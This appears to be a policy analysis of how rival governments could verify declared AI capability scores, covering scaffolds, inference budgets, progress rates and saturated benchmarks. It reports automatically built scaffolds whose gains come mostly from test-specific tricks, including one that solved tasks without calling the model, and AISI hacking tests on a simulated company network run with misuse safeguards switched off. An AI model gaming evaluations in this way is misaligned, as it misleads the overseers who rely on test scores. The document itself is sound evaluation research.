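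The kind of text they choose may matter less. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's code-based figures may make recent models look better than they are, since companies now train more heavily on code. Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture, and got similar results with all three, though results from individual sources within each group agreed less closely. A mixture of sources would therefore be safer than a single one.

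The sample would have to be large. OpenAI admits that its own sample is small, according to thezvi. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it. If the losses on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, a test on a million tokens would have a margin of error of 1.96 × 2/√1,000,000, or about 0.004. That is small enough to detect a year of progress at the earlier rate of 0.022, but the margin for a test on 10,000 tokens would be 0.04, which is too large. Real margins would be somewhat wider, because tokens in the same document tend to be easy or hard together.

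Finally, the governments would have to fix how much preceding text the model may read before each prediction, since more context usually makes the next token easier to predict. Checking a declared loss would also require access to the base model. Customers normally get only the post-trained product, so Country B could not check the loss by buying a subscription, as it might check a public model's test score.

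### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan proposes following several measures together instead. According to oaoage's summary, Anthropic intends to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It will also share data with OpenAI and others, and keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no solid science of alignment yet.

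Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing the share of AI research that AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like these.

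O'Shei would replace loss with tests, in isolated environments, of whether a model completes tasks and respects limits on its access, because loss doesn't show what an agent would do with somebody's credentials. But the results of these tests would soon be out of date, like other test scores, because they depend on scaffolds and inference budgets.

Two governments would find loss more useful alongside a capability score than in place of one. If Country A's score rose while its loss stayed at 0.80, Country B could infer that the gain probably came from post-training, a better scaffold or a larger budget. A lower loss would show that Country A had a new base model, and that earlier scores and allowances no longer applied to its best system. If neither figure changed, Country B still couldn't rule out careless testing. Country A's own evaluators might catch that, but Country B would have to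 trust people whom Country A had chosen and given access to its facilities.

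## How much an unchanged model's score can rise

In the invented example, Heron 4 gained nine points in June from a new scaffold alone. If real models with frozen weights rarely gain that much, or gain it only once, one careful test per model is enough. If large gains recur, a declaration about a frozen model also goes out of date, and Country A has to test the model again.

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review of enhancements suggests large gains, but its estimates combine many different tests and models. More recent studies hold the model fixed and change only its scaffold or inference budget.

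### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a test of general assistant tasks, such as finding a fact by browsing the web and reading a file. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) compared three scaffolds on it, using five models and the same 139 questions. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts at every question. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

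The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Another uses the same model as a planner, an actor that carries out the plan, and a rater that can send the work back. The last has the model write a complete plan before executing it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Gap between best and worst (95% interval) |
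|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 | 66 | 14 (7 to 22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 | 60 | 10 (2 to 20) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 | 22 | 20 (12 to 29) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 (10 to 24) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 (2 to 13) |

No scaffold was best for every model. The Claude models did best with three roles, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 did best with a plan written in advance. Haiku did worse with such a plan than with the simple loop. On the easier questions, Opus did best with ReAct. If two governments agreed on one standard scaffold, the scores would therefore understate some models' capabilities more than others'.

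The intervals make the smallest gap look more certain than it is. The best score minus the worst cannot be negative, so an interval for it will almost never include zero. When Starace directly compared GPT-5.5's results under ReAct and under the advance plan, the interval ran from −2 to 13 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

Starace's headline figure is a 28-point gap for Opus, with an interval of 21 to 36, which is larger than any gap in the table. It leaves out the many Claude attempts that a software fault ended early, whereas the table counts them as wrong. The fault occurred after the software had trimmed web addresses from a long conversation, so it probably affected long attempts at hard questions most. Leaving those out would inflate the scores of the two more elaborate scaffolds. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

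ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. These differences make it hard to say why the other two scaffolds did better, but they matter less for a declaration, which would list the tools as part of the scaffold. Those two had identical tools, and on the harder questions only Haiku's and Gemini's scores clearly differed between them, by 20 and 11 points. Starace also ran every model with reasoning mode off to save money. A scaffold that forces a model to plan may add less when the model already plans in its own reasoning.

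Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That prediction failed on the harder questions, where the gaps, excluding the faulty attempts, were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. *HarnessX* (2026), which used one model to improve the scaffolds of others, found that the weakest models usually gained the most. On ALFWorld, a test of simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44 points, GPT-5.4 gained 21 and Sonnet 4.6 gained 11. A government therefore can't assume that its best model has nothing left to gain, or that it has more to gain than weaker models.

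All three GAIA scaffolds existed on the day of the test. The study therefore measures how much a tester would have missed at the start by picking the wrong scaffold, rather than a gain that arrives months later.

### What a larger inference budget adds

With a larger budget, a model can reason for longer before it answers, which gives it time to notice a mistake or abandon a bad approach. It can also make several attempts, which raised Heron 4's score in the first example because a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. At a 40% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But a model that must submit one answer has to choose among its attempts. If it submits the most common answer, and all the wrong attempts agree, it submits the right answer only if at least three of the five attempts are right. The probability of that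 is 32%, lower than the 40% for a single attempt. At a 60% chance per attempt, the same vote raises the chance of success to 68%.

A reliable way to check answers brings the result back to 92%. Hackers often have such a check, but a doctor can't run a program to check a diagnosis. The same increase in budget can therefore raise the score much more on a hacking test than on a medical one.

Early reasoning models' scores on maths tests and some other reasoning tests often rose from about 20% to about 80% when the models used 100 times more computation per question. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation, or about nine for each doubling.

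Scores rise less when budgets grow beyond what testers now normally use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six leading models from May 2025 to March 2026 much larger budgets on five tests (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The models could submit new answers repeatedly, and when a conversation became too long, they summarised the earlier part and carried on. The last column of the table divides each gain by the logarithm of the increase in budget.

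| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
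| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues count a model as having levelled off when a tenfold increase in its token budget adds less than one point to its score. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, although their scores can appear to have levelled off because the budget grew so little. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems, so each is worth about eight points.

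A flat curve may also reflect how the model spends its budget. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten short attempts instead of one long one, the success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so a user would get the same rates only if they could always identify a correct attempt.

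The table also somewhat overstates the budget gains. In half the runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it gave no feedback, but a run still counted as a success if any answer was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered most results.

### Hacking tests at larger budgets

Scores rise most on hacking tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less. An average run at the highest limit cost about $10, which a rival's security service could afford.

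AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on longer attacks by up to 59%, with no levelling off. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models levelled off on the longer of the two attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck at an early stage, and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. On a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

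AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the gain as a rise in the model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes with 80% reliability, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had estimated that horizons measured at the smaller budget double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold rise, or 2.8 doublings, equals about 13 months of progress in new models.

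The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI says its longest task takes 12 hours. But AISI describes a recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks. If Country A declared the 40 minutes without stating the budget, Country B could underestimate the model's horizon sixfold on the day the declaration arrived.

The models did not improve between the low-budget and higher-budget results. AISI calculated the low-budget results by counting every success after the limit as a failure. The models had the extra capability from the beginning, but using it required a larger budget.

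### Scaffolds that learn the test

Developers now improve scaffolds automatically. One model attempts a set of tasks, another reads the records of its failures and edits the scaffold, and the process repeats. The final score can be much higher than the first, but some of the rise may come from tricks that work only on those tasks.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split such gains into three parts:

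total gain = tricks specific to the test + extra computation + remainder

They measured the effect of the tricks by removing every one they could find from the new scaffold and recording how far the score fell. They measured the effect of extra computation by running the old scaffold with the new one's computation budget. The rest of the increase is an upper limit on genuine improvement, because they may have missed some tricks.

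Scores rose by a statistically significant amount in 21 of the 25 combinations of model, test and improvement method studied. On average, 54% of the gain came from tricks, 14% from extra computation and at most 32% from better design. On ALFWorld, the improved scaffold for one very small model solved every practice task without calling the model. The scaffold had become an ordinary 503-line program, with a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of household object. On a maths test, a scaffold for Claude Opus 4.8 added 49 points, all by exploiting patterns in the answers.

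Results were better in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, four small models gained between 8 and 33 points with the method that rewrites the scaffold's code, and most of that gain remained when tricks were removed. But two of the four did worse than before on tasks that the process had not used. Opus 4.8, by far the strongest model in the study, used a different method and gained nothing on this test.

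Other studies found that gains carry over to new tasks. In *Raven* (2026), an automatically improved scaffold raised a frozen model's scores on unseen tasks in all seven tests, by up to 15.4 points. The model was Qwen3.6-27B. This is good evidence of real improvement, though the unseen tasks came from the same seven tests, and Ding and colleagues warn that tasks from one test can share quirks.

Automatic improvement also lets an old model's score keep rising, because the models that write its scaffolds get better. *MLExpert* (2026) took a small OpenAI model fixed in April 2025 and had newer models write scaffolds for it. On competition maths problems from years not used in the search, the small model scored 38.1% with a scaffold by one version of the writer and 43.7% with a scaffold by a version with further training. The sample was only 90 problems, so the difference could be chance, but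 the second scaffold did better in all three years.

More rounds of search can help too. *MemoHarness* (2026) ran ten rounds and raised a score on financial analysis from 60% to 77%, and the later rounds still produced useful changes. On a programming test where the model already scored 90%, the gain was only 7 points.

A model whose weights stay fixed cannot memorise test answers that leak after its training. Those answers can reach it only through the scaffold, either through a trick written into the software or through a web search. Country B would find a large gain from a new scaffold more convincing if the test ran offline on tasks the scaffold's designers had never seen.

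### The same model tested months later

The most direct evidence would be repeated tests of one model version over many months. The closest published results each fall short of this in some way.

The largest apparent gain is in programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% with an early scaffold, SWE-agent, to 53.6% with a later one, PatchPilot. Pimpale and colleagues, whom Starace cites, put the best score at 62.2%. However, Anthropic released two versions under this name, in June and October 2024, so retraining may account for some of the gain of 20 to 29 points. For the stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the survey's scores range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that difference may come from comparing two different models.

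METR, whose time-horizon measurements use mostly software tasks, found no gain from newer scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with current versions of Claude Code and Codex, the specialised scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, then about three months old, and GPT-5, then about six months old. METR resampled the results to allow for chance. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

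METR also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. That contrasts sharply with AISI's hacking results, though AISI says its findings may not extend to all software tasks. One weakness of METR's comparison is that Claude Code and Codex were built mainly for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run without anyone present. METR's adaptations of them were also rough, and its tests could easily have missed a modest gain.

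*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested models on reusing neuroscience data, likewise found that a different scaffold did not significantly change Claude Opus's scores and lowered a GPT model's. But a better prompt raised scores significantly. A rule that counted only new software as a change of scaffold would miss such gains.

A model's score can change because the test changed. In January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as the same method with more tasks. An older model's time horizon can differ between the two versions because the tasks are different, so the two figures alone don't show whether anyone has learned to get more out of the model.

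Scoring can matter as much. METR reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that in March it corrected a mistake in its statistical formula, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% without any new test runs. The choice of tasks had an even larger effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at a few of those tasks, which ask it to optimise something, rather than that it had seen them in training. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

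If Country A re-tested an unchanged model after changes like these, Country B could easily mistake the effect of a new formula for a gain or loss in capability. Both governments would need to recompute the old result with the new formula and tasks before comparing it with the new one.

### Gains against measurement error

A reporting threshold has to exceed the margin of error, which is wide for time horizons. METR says its intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The sixfold rise that AISI found from a larger budget is well outside such a margin, but a 30% improvement from a better scaffold would be too small to distinguish from error.

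The margin grows as a model approaches the test's limit. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and AISI reports very large upper margins for models that solve nearly all of its longest tasks. Models can approach that limit quickly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the suite that METR enlarged in January was already nearly too easy by the end of February.

Comparing two results on the same tasks reduces the error considerably. METR thinks that most of its uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set, and that part largely cancels if the old and new scaffolds face identical tasks. Only the tasks whose outcome changes matter. If the new scaffold solves *b* tasks that the old one failed and fails *c* that the old one solved, out of *n*, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its 95% margin is

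1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

In June, Heron 4 solved 142 of 200 tasks, up from 124. If it solved 26 new tasks and failed 8 that it had solved before, the 9-point gain has a margin of error of 5.6 points and is probably real. If Country A had used a different set of 200 tasks in June, the margin would be 9.2 points, and Country B could not rule out chance.

But if engineers keep tuning a scaffold on the same tasks, they may end up with something like the 503-line program. Country A can avoid both problems if it has archived the March model and scaffold. It would run both the old and new scaffolds on the same set of tasks, which neither group of engineers had seen. On 200 tasks with changes like those above, a reporting threshold of about 6 points would exclude most chance rises. Smaller real gains would also go unreported unless Country A used many more tasks.

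### Which gains come early and which come late

The best-supported gains were available almost at once. A tester can try several existing scaffolds and a range of budgets soon after receiving a model. METR already uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, as part of an evaluation that takes at least one to two weeks. If Country A tested scaffolds and budgets thoroughly and declared a curve of scores at different budgets, it would probably capture most of the 14-point or larger gap for Opus on GAIA, as well as the rise on hacking tests up to the largest budget it tried. A single score from one scaffold and a small budget would look stale within weeks, mainly because the first test was too limited.

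Later gains need something that didn't exist at the time of the first test, such as a better idea for a scaffold or a stronger model to write one. Cheaper computation has a similar effect, because more users can then afford large computing budgets. The studies of automatic improvement make late gains of 10 to 15 points plausible on some tests, mostly for small models, but METR's comparison found none for two leading models after three and six months. This is too little evidence to stop re-testing frozen models, but it supports re-testing them less often than new models are tested.

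Repeated tests of frozen models could measure how much their scores rise over time. Testers would archive several models and retest each after three, six and twelve months on new, hidden tasks. Each time, they would run the model with its original scaffold and budget, then with the newest scaffold at the same budget, and finally with the newest scaffold and ten times the budget. The first run would show how hard the new tasks were. The difference between the first two would be the gain from later scaffolds, and the last run would add the effect of a larger budget. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed testing one model with four scaffolds, which would show how much tools can add but not when the gains arrive.

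Openly released models would be the easiest to follow because anyone can archive them. Their gains might underestimate those of the strongest closed models, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation. Following closed models would require developers to keep old versions available for the full year. If the scaffold gain stayed within the margin of error for a year in most models, the two governments could stop re-testing frozen ones. If it kept growing, they could use its measured monthly rate to set the allowance in a declared range.

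## How quickly new models and harder tests overtake a declaration

A declared score can become outdated because engineers get better results from the declared model, or because the country builds a better one. People who worry mainly about the declared model want governments to re-test it with new scaffolds and larger budgets. Others worry more about its successors and want prompt reports of every stronger model, including models that a company uses only internally.

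Re-tests can reveal large gains, such as the sevenfold rise in time horizon that AISI got from a larger inference budget, but a careful first test would have found most of them. If the first test was careful, how far a declared score falls behind depends mostly on how fast companies build better models.

### Rates of progress up to late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon suit this question because neither is capped at 100%. According to the data-visualisation site Globaia, Epoch AI's index combines more than fifty tests on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. METR's main time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, whereas AISI's requires 80% reliability. The last column below shows growth over eight months, which is the oldest a declared figure can get with tests every six months and a two-month lag.

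| Measure | Period or estimate | Rate | Growth in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, best model | Before April 2024 | 8 points a year | 5 points |
| Epoch's index, best model | Since April 2024 | 15 points a year | 10 points |
| METR's time horizon | METR's older estimate | Doubles every 7 months | 2.2 times |
| METR's time horizon | 2023 to April 2026 | Doubles every 129 days | 3.7 times |
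| AISI's time horizon for hacking | Estimate of November 2025 | Doubles every 8 months | 2 times |
| AISI's time horizon for hacking | Estimate of February 2026 | Doubles every 4.7 months | 3.3 times |

All these rates are uncertain. The seven-month doubling, which IFP still used in its 2026 report, means the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year. The 129-day figure, from Globaia's chart of METR's data, means about 7-fold growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts it at about 10-fold, based on METR's revised tasks. Depending on which rate is right, the true horizon after eight months would be between 2.2 and 4.6 times the declared one.

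The 2024 speed-up in Epoch AI's index also appears in METR's time horizon, where Epoch finds a speed-up of 40% from October 2024. Epoch checked the finding in April 2026, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and testing how well they predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact rate.

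The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on maths and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. A declared score on a maths test may therefore go out of date faster than one on work that is harder to mark.

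Hacking scores also seem to go out of date quickly. AISI nearly halved its estimated doubling time within three months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then surpassed the projections. If two governments had set a reporting interval in November 2025 using the best available estimate, by February they would have had reason to shorten it.

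### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, but it is less clear that the whole field has. Anthropic tracks its models on a private version of Epoch's index. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

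When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fitted two straight lines to these scores, one for the period before a chosen model and one for the period after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Moving the break by one model therefore changed the estimated speed-up from 1.9 to 4.3 times. Claude Opus 4.7, announced about a week after Mythos Preview, fell close to the earlier line, though it was a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

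METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

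METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's figure is higher than one Anthropic had published, mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. A rival government that saw only released models would have underestimated both the pace and the current level.

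When METR added models from other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025 and then caught up, the trend in its own models exaggerates progress in the field, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if other developers tuned their earlier models to these tests, the scores overstated those models' ability, and 1.4 is too low.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough check on the catching-up explanation. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 154, and Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had 150. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 174. Anthropic's best score had risen by 24 points and the highest score overall by 20, so catching up accounts for only about 4 points of Anthropic's gain.

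A gain of 20 points is more than the usual 15, but it is weak evidence of a new trend. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4. The rate of gain also depends on which models are compared. The best score rose by about 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 19 from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. IFP found no recent speed-up in Epoch's data as of August 2026, so the case for an industry-wide speed-up may rest largely on a single model released in November.

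Whether the faster pace lasts depends partly on its cause. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Before METR's assessment, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Outsiders can't fully determine the cause because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

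The dispute is over how far a score declared every six months falls behind before the next one arrives. Over eight months, the gain is 10 points at the post-2024 rate, 14 at 1.4 times that rate, and 19 at Anthropic's recent rate.

Two governments would also have trouble adjusting their reporting schedule in time if AI progress sped up. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, found that they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but they used simulated data with one clear change in pace. With real data, researchers still disagreed in November 2026 about a change that METR dates to October 2025.

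Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She argues from METR's findings that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If rival states tied their reports to the pace of progress, they could expect similar disputes, with less shared evidence.

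### What an old declaration would have missed

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

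A government relying on the figure from thirteen months earlier would have believed that AI agents failed almost all such work. Better scaffolds may account for some of the 39-point increase. On other tests, late gains of 10 to 15 points seem plausible for an unchanged model, but even gains of that size would explain less than half of the increase. Anthropic's announcement also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a declared score for either model would have been about half the best result on the day Fable 5.2's score appeared.

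Results on AISI's hardest hacking test changed more abruptly. For this test, the institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while their recent predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

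These results don't show that a customer could use either model to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the safeguards against misuse on all three models, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so this does not explain why Sol failed and its successors succeeded.

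If Country A had declared Sol's result, its declared score would have been 0%. An allowance of 13 points, like the one for Heron 4, would have raised the top of the range to 13%. Re-testing Sol would not have shown the change, but promptly reporting GPT-6 Astra would have, if the rule also required a new test.

Each new best model may also come from a different company. Globaia counts 12 changes of lead developer on Epoch's index between March 2023 and November 2026, or about one every four months. A rule that tracked only one named company's models would often miss the strongest model in the country.

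### When a test becomes too easy

Models reached the top score on Zero Energy almost as soon as AISI published the results. Two models have completed the test on every attempt. A much stronger third model would do the same, so Country B would learn nothing new from a report on it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

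The two governments could still compare how long each success took and what it cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computation, according to Thesis9. If its successor needed one hour and $10, Country B would learn of an improvement that the success rate could not show. But a cheaper success on the same network is not evidence that the model could break into a harder one.

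Models take longer to approach the highest possible score on ordinary question tests. The standard example is MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces its history. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. The best models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

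### Linking an old test to a harder one

Governments can replace a full test without losing the earlier record if some models take both versions. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*. The expected score, ignoring lucky guesses, is

score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Models far below that point all score near zero and models far above it all score near 100%, so a test can only distinguish models whose capability is fairly close to its difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers for about 200 models and 40 tests, using existing results.

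In the Heron example, *a* is 1 and the original hacking test has a difficulty of 0. Heron 4, as retrained in August, and Heron 5 take both the original test and a harder edition. Heron 6 and Heron 7 take only the harder edition, and the formula gives their scores on the original. All the figures are again invented.

| Model | First edition | Harder edition | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 4 | 78% | 20% | 1.3 |
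| Heron 5 | 91% | 42% | 2.3 |
| Heron 6 | 97% (calculated) | 70% | 3.5 |
| Heron 7 | 99% (calculated) | 87% | 4.5 |

The harder edition is 2.65 units above the first based on Heron 4's results, and 2.64 based on Heron 5's. Each model improves on the last by roughly one unit, but the gains on the first edition shrink from 13 points to 6 and then 2. The last improvement raises the score on the harder edition by 17 points.

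The accuracy of the link depends on the models that took both tests. If the harder edition also has 200 tasks, random variation in Heron 4's 20% score could shift that edition's estimated difficulty by about 0.35 units, a third of the gap between Heron 4 and Heron 5. More shared models would reduce this error. They would not correct the link if Country A had tuned all of them to the first edition, because the harder edition would then look more difficult than it is, and every later model would look stronger than it is.

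Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for capability is also a simplification. If a model improved greatly at hacking and barely at biology, the index might show a moderate gain. Two governments worried about hacking would do better to link several hacking tests than to exchange a general index.

An index has to change as models near the maximum score on its tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in July the group added 13 tests to its collection and used seven of its latest additions in the index. Refitting the index can shift old scores by a few points even though the models haven't changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 134.9 in one of Epoch's tables and 135.8 in another. If scores rise 15 points a year, a three-point shift would look like more than two months of progress. A declaration would therefore need to name the index version.

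### When METR's tasks are too short

METR's margin of error grows near the limit of its test because METR can place a horizon only between tasks a model completes and tasks it fails. The longest tasks in its suite take a person about 30 hours, according to Lee, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 129 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress.

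METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, predicted that METR's results would therefore not show a significant difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The post also cites Epoch AI's finding that Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of software, which Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. A model with a 12-hour horizon can thus succeed at some much longer tasks.

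Longer tasks would fix the problem for a while, but they are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do each task, so Lee estimates that timing one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. He also doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers with several weeks to spare.

GPT-6 Astra nearly completed another test suite years earlier than its designers had expected. The suite measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can do without writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Because the model nearly completed the suite, the estimate is uncertain, and the wider plausible range is 8 minutes to an hour.

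### If large jumps came every week or every day

In the most concerning scenarios IFP describes for automated AI research, jumps at least as large as the one at Claude Mythos could arrive weekly or daily.

No schedule in use today could keep up with weekly or daily jumps in capability. If the jumps were weekly, a six-monthly test would miss about 25 of them, and Country B's newest score could be 35 jumps out of date before the next one arrived. If they were daily, it could be about 240 jumps out of date. Even monthly tests with results delivered instantly would leave Country B up to four weekly jumps behind. Testing would also take too long, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and by then Country A would have a better one.

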